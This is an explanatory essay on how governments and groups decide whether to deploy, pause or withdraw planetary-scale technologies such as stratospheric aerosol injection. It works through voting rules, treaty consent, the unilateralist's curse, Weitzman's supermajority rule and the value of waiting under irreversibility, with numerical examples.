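# How societies decide to deploy, pause and withdraw planetary-scale technologies

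## What counts as a planetary-scale technology, and what there is to decide

A technology is planetary-scale if one party's use of it changes conditions for people everywhere, whether or not they agreed to it. Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer fit this definition, and so do nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, because their fallout drifts across borders. Solar geoengineering, a group of methods for cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space, would fit too, but nobody has yet used any of them at full scale. Many people now include the most capable AI systems. Since 1945, governments, companies and scientists have gone ahead with some of these technologies, suspended work on others, and withdrawn a few after much of the world had come to rely on them.

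Suppose India decides to cool the planet by 1 °C, and the United States and China object. The likely method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulfur high in the atmosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect sunlight, as happens after a large volcanic eruption. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) examines which states could do this by the middle of the century. It would take one to ten million tonnes of sulfur a year and roughly a hundred to several hundred special aircraft, which do not exist today. The direct cost would be tens of billions of dollars a year. Ten states have the aerospace industry to build such a fleet: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

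India probably has the technical ability to deploy, but Horton and colleagues doubt that it could carry the programme through. China could cut off the ingredients India's drug industry depends on, and either China or the United States could attack India's digital infrastructure. They think only the United States and China could deploy against strong opposition, and nobody can know in advance how a dispute between those two would end. A very rich individual might be able to pay for deployment, but aircraft makers depend so heavily on their home governments that they would be unlikely to build the fleet if those governments objected.

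These conclusions are provisional, and they assume that the United States and China stay far ahead of everyone else until at least mid-century. They also concern one aggressive programme, which the three researchers do not recommend and which would cool the planet more than twice as fast as it is now warming. Any of the ten states could start a smaller programme. SRM360, a site that covers solar geoengineering, likewise expects in its guide *Unilateral Deployment* that powerful countries would face constraints that weaken the case for acting alone.

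India's opponents in this story can apply pressure in many ways, but they have no vote. There is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling methods, according to *Who decides?* (2026), an article from ARIA, the British research agency that runs a £56.8 million programme on them.

### The features that matter

The effects cross borders and vary by region. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that aerosol injection could begin to lower the average global temperature within months. But it would also alter rainfall, and for some regions, some climate models project more rain while others project less. A country might suffer a drought after its neighbour's deployment and struggle to show that the deployment caused it, because the climate also varies by chance.

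Nobody can opt out of a planetary-scale technology. A government can forbid farmers to plant a new crop, but it cannot keep aerosols out of the stratosphere above its territory.

Aerosol injection differs from burning fossil fuels in that only a few parties are needed to start it. Burning fossil fuels also changes the climate for everyone, but through the emissions of many countries at once. Cooling with aerosols is cheap enough that the party that wants the most of it, which economists call a free driver, could set the level for everyone by acting alone. When many well-meaning parties could each start a harmful project, it also tends to go ahead because one of them overestimates its value. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

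Finally, the effects may outlast the decision and the people who made it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes deliberate interventions in the Earth system that could have implications for centuries.

All of this is a matter of degree, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is the hardest example to place. A small number of companies build these systems at great expense. An aerosol layer reaches everybody through the movement of air, while an AI system reaches people through sale, copying, misuse or a failure of control. Whether frontier AI belongs on the list therefore depends on how capable the systems are and how far they spread. ARIA compares the governance of cooling methods with that of nuclear weapons and AI safety, where states also worry about sovereignty, advantage and who might act first. ARIA makes this comparison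 in two sentences and doesn't argue for it, but it explains why people discuss these subjects together.

### Six separate decisions

The common question of whether the world should "allow" a technology combines several decisions. Researching a technology means studying it in theory, in models or in a laboratory. Testing means trying it in the world at a small scale to learn something. Deploying means using it at a scale meant to have its full effect. A party that has begun any of these can pause, later resume, or withdraw the technology altogether. Someone can, without contradiction, favour research but oppose deployment, or oppose a deployment but fear what would happen if it stopped overnight. The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), a report on how the United States should study solar geoengineering, separately lists decisions about research activities, governance mechanisms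 and possible deployment.

A country can research, test, pause and resume work on a technology without ever deciding whether to deploy it, as the United States did with Project West Ford during the Cold War. The US Air Force planned to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit, where they would form a belt around the Earth and reflect military radio signals. Astronomers in several countries feared for their observations. As Horton and colleagues recount, the US government promised to launch nothing more until American and foreign scientists had evaluated the first test. That test, in October 1961, failed because the needles did not disperse. The government then announced a second launch, promised to consult scientists more closely, and carried it out successfully in May 1963. Communications satellites soon made the idea obsolete, so the government never had to decide whether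 to deploy it.

The boundaries between these steps are disputed, and a state can benefit from leaving them unsettled. ARIA funded three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other actors negotiating over aerosol injection. None produced a framework. Players representing states used the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Role-play cannot predict what real governments would do, but they too could exploit unclear boundaries. Horton and colleagues describe a deployment large enough to alter the stratosphere worldwide but small enough for the state behind it to argue that it does no significant harm across borders, which is the threshold in international law.

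### Moratoria, bans and phase-outs

A moratorium is meant to suspend an activity temporarily, while a ban prohibits it with no planned end. A phase-out is the scheduled withdrawal of a technology already in use, usually with time allowed for substitutes. The case for a moratorium often rests on option value, which is what a party gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more.

Every moratorium raises the question of what must be true, or who must agree, before it ends. The West Ford moratorium was to last until the first experiment had been evaluated. But the launch failed, leaving almost nothing to evaluate, and the government that had promised the moratorium also decided what to do next.

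These measures also differ in legal force. Binding law includes treaties, which create duties between states, and national statutes, which create duties for people and companies within one country. A non-binding decision, such as most resolutions of the UN General Assembly, records what governments think should happen and puts political pressure on any that act otherwise. Voluntary restraint, such as the West Ford promise, is a party's own choice to hold back, which it can reverse at will. In a 1963 resolution, the General Assembly asked states to consult one another before potentially harmful space experiments. The Outer Space Treaty later made this a binding duty, but no state has ever formally invoked the consultation clause.

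### How groups vote

Unanimity requires every party to agree, so each holds a veto. Consensus means adopting a proposal without a vote when no party formally objects. A simple majority is more than half the votes, and a supermajority is a required share above one half, such as two thirds or three quarters. Suppose twelve states consider a moratorium, with seven in favour, three against and two abstaining.

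| Rule | What the moratorium needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | 6 of 10 | Passes |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 7 of 10 | Passes |
| Three quarters of votes cast | 8 of 10 | Fails |
| Two thirds of all members | 8 of 12 | Fails |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails if any opponent objects |
| Unanimity | 12 of 12 | Fails |

The two abstentions matter only when the rule counts all members. Consensus depends on whether the three opponents are willing to object openly, which a tally cannot show. States sometimes accept a text they dislike. At the Antarctic conference of 1959, which also had twelve participants, Argentina, Australia and Chile resisted a formula that set territorial claims aside. According to Horton and colleagues, all three accepted it once the Soviet Union had tacitly done so and the United States had pressed them in public.

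What happens when a vote fails also matters, because a single refusal stops deployment if it needs everyone's permission, but lets deployment go ahead if a moratorium needs everyone's agreement. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed requiring such permission for space experiments, which would have given other states a veto in practice. The United States rejected this as too restrictive, and both accepted a French compromise that required consultation but gave no state a veto.

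### Why a treaty binds only the states that accept it

Even a large majority of states usually cannot impose a treaty on the minority. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the basic agreement on how treaties work, separates adopting a text from consenting to be bound by it. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless they choose a different rule by the same majority. In other negotiations, all the states that drew up the text must agree. Adoption settles the wording but does not oblige any state to follow the treaty. A state becomes a party once it has consented to be bound, often by ratification, and the treaty is in force for it.

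The Convention calls every other state a third state. Under Article 34, a treaty gives a third state neither obligations nor rights unless that state consents (United Nations, 1980). For an obligation, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to create it and that the third state accept it expressly in writing. If the twelve states in the example voted on a treaty text under a two-thirds rule, the seven supporters could adopt it, and the three opponents could decline to join and carry on as before.

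States can consent in advance to decisions they may later dislike. Members of the United Nations have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and some treaties let a majority of the parties tighten certain rules for all of them. Custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law, can also create duties without a treaty. A state may also change course without a treaty obligation to do so. France and China declined to join the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but France announced a move to underground testing in 1974 and China made the same change in 1980. Both acted under outside pressure and, as Horton and colleagues argue, probably with American technical help.

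### Three sources of irreversibility

Irreversibility is the degree to which an action's effects are impossible, slow or costly to undo. The cause can be physical. Some ozone-depleting chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades after their release, so ending production does not quickly end the damage. The West Ford needles were much less irreversible, since they were expected to fall back and burn up within a few years.

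Knowledge is another source. A government can dismantle its bombs, but its physicists still know how to build them. Much the same is true of a published laboratory method, or of an AI model that thousands of people have already copied.

Investment and dependence can also make withdrawal difficult or harmful, even where the physical effect would fade fast. Sulfur droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. But if they had been masking much warming while greenhouse gases built up, a sudden stop would cause that warming to appear rapidly, which is known as termination shock. Factories, jobs and military plans can create dependence too. Horton and colleagues expect that even a small deployment would change governments' positions, but they leave open whether this would make later deployments easier or harder.

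### The choice of cases

Nuclear weapons tests, two kinds of genetic research, ozone-depleting chemicals, solar geoengineering and frontier AI are useful to compare because they differ in the decision rule, in who can act alone, and in what happened. Only a few states could test nuclear weapons, and they negotiated limits directly with one another. Many laboratories could do recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists and funding bodies imposed moratoria on both and later lifted them. Ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when governments agreed to phase them out. Solar geoengineering has been the subject of international decisions, although nobody has yet used it at full scale.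 Private companies make many of the decisions to release, pause or withdraw frontier AI systems.

These varied cases help to show how restraint comes about and breaks down, but not how often it works. Well-documented cases tend to be the dramatic ones, and a technology that its developers quietly dropped, or that spread without dispute, leaves much less to study. The same caution applies to the historical argument of Horton and colleagues. They find that, in three Cold War episodes, Antarctic research went ahead when both superpowers supported it, atmospheric nuclear tests ceased when both opposed them, and the status of space experiments like West Ford was never fully settled when the two disagreed. Each episode fits their theory, but there is only one for each combination of views, and the nuclear episode fits only if one allows for the eleven years that France took to change course and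 the seventeen that China took. They claim only prima facie support for the theory.

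## Why unanimous agreement is rarely available

Under a unanimity rule, anyone who expects a decision to make them worse off can block it. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell built a theory of taxation on this idea. Wicksell wanted parliaments to vote on each public project together with the taxes that would pay for it, as Thomas explains in *Knut Wicksell* (2023). If a project was worth more than it cost, some division of the cost would leave everybody better off, so everybody could vote for it. If no division won everyone's support, Wicksell took that as the only possible proof that the project was not worth its cost.

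Suppose three villages are considering a flood wall that costs 90. The wall is worth 60 to the largest village, 30 to the middle one and 15 to the smallest, or 105 in all. If each village paid 30, the smallest would lose 15 and vote no. But if the largest paid 50, the middle one 26 and the smallest 14, all three would gain. If the wall were worth only 80 in total, no division of the cost could satisfy everyone, and the villages would be right not to build it.

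Wicksell accepted approximate unanimity in practice, perhaps three quarters or seven eighths of the votes, and he worried that a minority with a veto might obstruct everything. A veto also does not protect anyone from a planetary-scale technology that a state can deploy without the group's permission.

### Bargaining costs and hold-outs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock took up Wicksell's problem by asking which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the group would have to decide. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they weigh two kinds of cost. External costs are what a person expects to suffer from decisions that others take against his wishes. These fall as the required share of votes rises, reaching zero at unanimity. Decision-making costs are the time and effort needed to reach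 agreement. These rise with the required share, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule has the lowest total cost, and in a sizable group it will often require less than unanimity.

The steep rise comes from hold-outs. The smallest of the three villages could refuse to agree unless it paid nothing. The other two would then have to pay 60 and 30, the full value of the wall to each, and the smallest would take the whole surplus of 15. But the other villages can make the same threat, and each has a reason to understate what the wall is worth to it. They may argue for years over a wall that would benefit all of them.

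In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where a zoning change fails if 20 percent of the neighbouring owners object. They argue that the consent of 80 percent is much easier to get than the consent of everyone, because the others can go ahead without a stubborn owner. They also expect the time and effort needed to reach agreement to rise with the number of people who must agree, probably at an increasing rate.

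Their theory supports both more and less demanding rules for planetary-scale technologies. They thought that a person who might suffer severe harm would insist on something close to unanimity and would accept a great deal of bargaining to get it. A country that fears a technology will disrupt its monsoon is in that position. They also considered the opposite extreme, a rule under which any single member can order action on behalf of the whole group. In their example, any resident of a town can have his street repaired at public expense, so the town spends far too much on streets. They thought such a rule was rare in real life. But a cheap technology that any of several states could use, with effects on everyone, creates a similar situation, so giving up on agreement can also do great harm.

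### The arithmetic of consent

Unanimity is hard to reach in a large group even if nobody bargains strategically. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only if 44 named states all ratify it, and the chance that 44 such parties would all accept is about 10%. For 193 parties, the number of UN members, it is about one in 20,000. For an even chance of unanimity among 193 states, each would have to be 99.6% likely to agree.

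Allowing a few refusals makes agreement much more likely. If only 40 of the 44 parties had to agree, the same proposal would pass 93% of the time. Under a three-quarters rule, it would fail about once in a million attempts.

Real states do not decide independently, because their governments consult allies, read the same scientific reports and react to the same crises. If the 44 states formed four blocs of eleven, and each bloc always voted together, there would be only four independent decisions, and all 44 states would agree 81% of the time. Shared opinions therefore make unanimity much more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

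Opposed interests make unanimous agreement less likely. If each of the 44 states has a 5% chance of refusing a proposal, each proposal will meet an average of 2.2 refusals. Most proposals pass if the refusals are concentrated on a few unpopular ones, but none passes if they are spread evenly, because every proposal then meets at least two. Refusals are spread this way when wording that wins over one state drives another away. The calculation also gives every state the same probability of refusing, although a single government determined to refuse reduces the chance of agreement to zero, however willing the others are.

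### The failure of consensus at COP31

In November 2026 the annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, without its main decision because countries objected to the text for opposite reasons. More than 130 countries wanted it to repeat the 2023 Dubai conference's commitment to move away from fossil fuels, according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted. The Turkish and Australian presidencies' final draft did not mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and others rejected it. After about two days of overtime the conference president, Murat Kurum, announced that there was no consensus and that the conference had not adopted the text. It was the first such failure since the 2009 conference in Copenhagen.

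The more than 130 countries that wanted the wording made up about two thirds of the nearly 200 taking part. A two-thirds rule might therefore have let them adopt it over the objections of countries that depend on selling oil and gas. Imposing it on those countries would have created the external costs that Buchanan and Tullock described. But the same process had produced the Dubai commitment by consensus three years earlier, so agreement among nearly 200 governments is possible.

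It is also hard to tell a sincere objection from a strategic one. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the EU rejected the idea that consensus alone justified accepting a weak text. Some observers and activists cited in Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* thought the EU took this stand to avoid promising more climate finance. Both accounts could be partly true, and a veto blocks agreement whatever the motive.

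The governments did reach some narrower agreements. They extended a programme on protecting workers and communities during the energy transition by three years, but Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked a decision on cutting emissions, according to the Delhi think tank CSE, quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). More than 90 countries also signed a separate pledge on electrification, according to Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes*. A voluntary pledge like this is useful even if half the world stays out, because each country that keeps it reduces emissions a little. A pledge not to deploy a technology is much weaker if even one capable state stays out, because that state can still impose the technology on everyone.

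### The unilateralist's curse

A capable state might go ahead alone out of self-interest or by honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, work out how often such mistakes would happen if every party cared only about the common good.

Suppose that N parties could each start a project, and that each wants to start it only if its true value is positive. Nobody knows the true value. Each party's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent. If p is the probability that a given party mistakes a harmful project for a good one, then (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody makes this mistake. The chance that at least one party acts is therefore

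P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the parties' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A party then wrongly judges the project worthwhile only if its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of about 0.16. The chance that at least one party acts is about 50% with four parties and 58% with five. It rises to 82% with ten, the number of states that Horton and colleagues think could build the aircraft for aerosol injection.

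In this model, the party with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high, although no party is reckless or biased. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him, but only one person had to think that a few rabbits would do little harm.

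The same mathematics applies when any one party can block a project. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If a resolution has a true value of +1 and the errors are as before, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and the chance of at least one veto is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many real vetoes reflect national interests, but they argue that giving many parties a veto would stop too many good projects even if all the parties were public-spirited.

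Under the same assumptions, five parties would do as follows under different rules:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a good project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party may act | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One chosen party decides | 16% | 84% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

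Requiring unanimity stops nearly every harmful project but also blocks more than half of the good ones. That may be worthwhile if the harm would be catastrophic and the benefit modest. For most other purposes, requiring four votes out of five instead of all five is only slightly less safe and lets many more good projects go ahead.

The figures depend heavily on the governments' errors being independent. If all five relied only on the same climate model, they would all be right or wrong together. The chance that any of them started a harmful project would fall from 58% to 16%, but a majority vote would not lower it further, because all five would make the same mistake.

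### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that parties in this position follow a principle of conformity. Each should become less willing to act alone, or to block alone, until the group as a whole no longer does too much or too little.

Parties can try to reach unanimous agreement by sharing evidence and discussing it. But talks are slow, the parties may not know who else could act, and when a discovery is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share its details at all. People also continue to disagree after hearing the same evidence.

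A party can also correct for the curse on its own. Before acting, it should ask what the project is probably worth, assuming that everyone else has considered it and decided not to act. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which projects' true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in the parties' estimates. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. They doubt that real decision-makers could manage such calculations, because people are poor at this kind of reasoning and a project's value is seldom available as a single number.

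The remaining approach is to let the group decide while each party keeps its own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Parties might defer to an existing law or institution, vote by majority, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though nobody would accept that rule. National law is of limited use for a global technology because the country that views the project most favourably would also be the most likely to permit it.

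It is also unclear who should vote. Counting only those able to carry out the project leaves out the millions of people it would affect. It also leaves out countries that could have developed the technology but decided not to because they thought it harmful, which biases the vote towards supporters. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine five nations able to carry out a geoengineering project. Four promise to respect a vote, while the fifth wants to take part but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding the fifth, since it would influence the others without giving up anything. Excluding it may be fair, but would leave the most dangerous party outside the agreement.

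### The historical record and the critics

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the opinion of their time. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a broader electorate, including the public, might have supported him. They also suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures.

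In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing. They offer two explanations for why defiance might have turned out well in the past. It may have been luck, as when a gambler wins a bad bet, or it may have partly offset a strong bias towards conformity. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now. But if the pressure to conform is still strong, adopting the principle could make matters worse. They also warn that the principle could help groups that are already powerful to act together, such as a cartel of mafia bosses that society would rather see break up.

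*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists people whose independence did great good, among them Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage independent action. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but holds that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning loners are a minor factor. It concludes that those who want to stop a project should give specific reasons for thinking it harmful. Several commenters replied that past experience is a poor guide to technologies whose effects are global and hard to reverse. They seem right about planetary-scale technologies, because a mistake with the whole atmosphere may affect everyone before anyone can correct it. A mistaken medical theory can also do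 great harm, but others can test it and abandon it.

Armstrong (2016) makes a different criticism in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He accepts the theory but thinks society already has ways to manage the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He also thinks a single city is very unlikely to start a geoengineering project against the rest of the world's wishes, because states settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where no such protections exist yet. His geoengineering example is less reassuring than he suggests, because solar geoengineering arguably meets all three descriptions, and there is still no agreement on who would decide about it.

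One commenter on the forum post objected that the curse concerns parties that want the same thing but disagree about the facts. Galileo and the Church had different values, so pooling their evidence might not have settled anything. Governments deciding how much to cool the planet would likewise disagree partly because they want different climates, and better information would not remove that conflict.

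### Weitzman's voting rule

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman proposes a voting rule for such conflicts of interest. He observes that the world cuts emissions too little because doing so is expensive and each country would like others to do the work. Cooling the planet with aerosols poses the opposite problem. It is cheap enough that a single country, the "free driver", can set the level for everyone, which results in too much cooling.

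Each nation i in his model has a preferred level of cooling, x_i, and the world receives a single level, y. A nation's loss depends on how far the actual level is from the one it prefers:

- If y is above x_i, the loss is λ(y − x_i).
- If y is below x_i, the loss is (1 − λ)(x_i − y).

λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how harmful too much cooling is compared with too little. Weitzman assumes that too much is worse, so λ is greater than one half. He suggests a value of three quarters, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. At that value, each unit of excess cooling does three times as much harm as each unit of shortfall.

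If nations can act alone, each can add particles until the cooling suits it, and nobody can easily remove them. The nation that wants the most cooling, known as the "free driver", therefore gets the level it wants, and the others get more than they want. Economists have since tested this prediction in laboratory experiments.

Weitzman then proves that the total loss is smallest under a supermajority rule in which an increase needs a share λ of the votes and a decrease needs only 1 − λ. When the level rises slightly, every voter who already has enough loses λ per unit, and every voter who still wants more gains 1 − λ. If F is the share of voters who already have enough, the increase reduces the total loss when (1 − λ)(1 − F) is greater than λF, or equivalently when F is less than 1 − λ. The level should therefore rise until a share 1 − λ of the voters have enough. Beyond that point, fewer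 than a share λ want more, so a vote to raise the level fails.

Take five nations of equal size, A to E, that prefer levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, and let λ be three quarters. Starting from 0, a proposal to raise the level to 1 has the support of B, C, D and E. That is 80% of the votes, so it passes. A proposal to go on to 2 has the support of only C, D and E, or 60%, and fails. The total losses at each level are:

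| Level | Total loss | Rule that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | Unanimity for any increase |
| 1 | 3.25 | Three quarters to raise, one quarter to lower |
| 2 | 4 | Simple majority |
| 3 | 5.75 | None of these |
| 8 | 19.5 | Unilateral action |

Simple majority gives the median nation's preferred level. Unilateral action is by far the worst outcome, because E gets the level it wants and the other four get much more cooling than they want. Unanimity does almost as well as Weitzman's three-quarters rule in this example, but that depends on the nations' preferences. If they preferred 0, 7, 8, 8 and 8, A's veto would hold the level at 0, with a total loss of 7.75. Unilateral action would give 8, with a loss of 6.75, and the three-quarters rule would give 7, with a loss of 6.

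The low threshold for reducing the level is essential. Under Weitzman's rule, one quarter of the votes is enough to turn the cooling down, so a cautious minority can undo an increase that went too far. Requiring a large majority for any change would protect the existing level, even if it was a mistake. Suppose that any change, up or down, needed three quarters of the votes, and that an early programme had already brought the level to 3. A, B and C would want less, but they could not lower it with only 60% of the votes.

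Wicksell's idea of sharing the costs also works in this example, at least in principle. Moving from 0 to 1 costs A 0.75 and saves each of the other four 0.25. If each of the four paid A 0.2, all five would gain slightly and could agree to the move. Moving on to 2 would cost A and B a total of 1.5 and save the other three a total of only 0.75, so no payments could win everyone's consent. Wicksell's test and Weitzman's rule therefore lead to the same level. But under Wicksell's test, A could hold out for almost the whole gain, and the other four would have reason to understate their savings. Weitzman's rule avoids this bargaining because it involves no payments, but it leaves A with a loss it never agreed to.

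### Would the rule work?

Weitzman assumes that every nation's losses rise at the same rates, and admits he has no strong foundation for this. The assumption matters because a vote counts how many people want more cooling, not how badly they want it. Suppose each unit of cooling disrupts A's rainfall so severely that A loses 3 per unit instead of 0.75. The total loss at level 1 would then be 5.5, against 3.5 at level 0, so the best level is 0, but the vote still gives 1. If instead E suffers deadly heat and loses 1.5 for each unit of cooling it lacks, the best level is 2, but the vote still gives 1. Since the effects of aerosol injection would differ by region, unequal losses are more likely than equal ones.

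The rule also needs agreed voting weights, which Weitzman suggests making proportional to population. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, so they could jointly block every increase and order any reduction. If each UN member had one vote, any 49 of the 193 could do the same, however small their populations. A government that knows what level of cooling it wants can work out which system favours it, and will argue for that one. Weitzman would like states to settle such rules before they know which side they will be on. That would be easier for a technology nobody has used yet, although countries already know roughly whether they are hot or cold, rich or poor.

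The hardest assumption to defend is that the free driver will obey the vote. In the example, E loses 1.75 under the three-quarters rule and nothing if it ignores the vote and cools the planet to level 8. A penalty would have to exceed 1.75 to deter it. Weitzman imagines an executive body that could impose penalties, but he concedes that very few precedents exist for binding international votes. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, can tighten some of its controls by a two-thirds vote, but the changes bind only states that have already joined.

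E has no obvious reason to join, because it is the one nation the rule must restrain and is worse off under the rule than under unilateral action, while the other four are better off. Weitzman says he has no good answer to why a country would accept such a limit, except to ask what the alternatives are. One alternative is for the other four to pay E. They would save 18 between them if the level were 1 instead of 8, more than enough to cover E's loss of 1.75. But paying for restraint would also encourage other nations to exaggerate how much cooling they want.

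How easily other states could restrain a free driver depends on which country it is. Weitzman thought that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could deploy if nobody opposed it. But if Horton and colleagues are right that only the United States and China could withstand strong opposition, other states could probably restrain a middle power by ordinary pressure, with or without a vote. A vote against the United States or China would be much harder to enforce.

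## Waiting, irreversibility and the cost of a ban that cannot be lifted

Weitzman's voting rule makes cooling easier to lower than to raise. The timing of a decision has a similar imbalance, because a government that delays using a technology can usually still use it later, but may be unable to undo the effects once it has.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that could be developed or left wild. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness in future, but they will learn more with time. Development is permanent, while land left wild can still be developed later. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for leaving the land alone for now, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion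 using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 70% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 30% chance of doing harm of 20. On average, deploying it now is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

This is better than nothing, so a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits favours deployment. But suppose governments could wait a few years, at a cost of 2 for research and for keeping the technology ready, and that the research would reveal the truth. If the technology turned out to be safe, they would deploy it and gain 10. If not, they would drop it and lose only the 2 they had already spent. Waiting is then worth

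0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5.

If they learned nothing from the research, they would face the same gamble, worth 1, after spending 2 on the delay, so waiting would be worth −1. The difference between 5 and −1 is 6, which is the harm of 20 that learning lets them avoid, multiplied by its 30% probability. Economists call this difference quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In this example, waiting is better than deploying now as long as it costs less than 6.

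The result changes if governments can reverse most of the harm. Suppose they could stop the technology early enough to lose only 5. Deploying now would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is better only if the possible loss exceeds about 6.7. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* considers the extreme case and concludes that if an investor can undo an investment completely, uncertainty has no effect on when to make it.

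All this assumes that governments will lift the moratorium once they know the technology is safe. If q is the probability that they do, waiting is worth 7q − 2, which beats deploying now only if q is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. If q is below 2/7, or about 29%, waiting has a negative value, and governments would do better to give up the technology at the start than to wait.

The voting rule can easily push q below these levels. If lifting the moratorium requires the consent of all 44 states in the earlier calculation, q is only about 10%. The moratorium is then worth about −1.3, even though each state is very likely to decide correctly.

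Governments might also lift a moratorium on a harmful technology. If r is the probability of that mistake, waiting is worth 7q − 6r − 2. The same formula covers imperfect research. If governments follow a study that is right 80% of the time, q is 0.8 and r is 0.2.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 |
| Deploy now | 1 |
| Deploy now, with most of the harm reversible | 5.5 |
| Wait, learn the truth and always act on it | 5 |
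| Wait, and follow a study that is right 80% of the time | 2.4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, but lift a needless moratorium only half the time | 1.5 |
| Wait, then deploy whatever the research has found | −1 |
| Wait, and never lift the moratorium | −2 |

A moratorium is therefore valuable only if people learn something during it and can act on what they learn. A moratorium that expires on a fixed date regardless of the evidence fails this test, and so does one that nobody can ever lift.

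### When waiting teaches nothing

Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, the prospect of learning more is not a reason to wait.

A small trial may help. Suppose a trial at one tenth of full scale would reveal the truth and risk a loss of 2 instead of 20. Even if it brought no benefit itself, the trial would be worth 5 − 0.6 = 4.4, much more than full deployment. But some effects appear only at full scale. Releasing a few tonnes of sulfur can show how droplets form in the stratosphere, but not how a worldwide layer would alter the monsoon.

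Waiting can also do permanent damage. If the technology would save lives, people may die during the delay, and a cost of 2 would then be far too low. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies another exception, for decisions about how much to do rather than whether to do it. The argument for holding back can then fail if people strongly prefer steady consumption, although the paper concludes that the argument holds more widely than economists had generally recognised.

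### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a new technology is easy to control while few people use it, but that nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify strict controls. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

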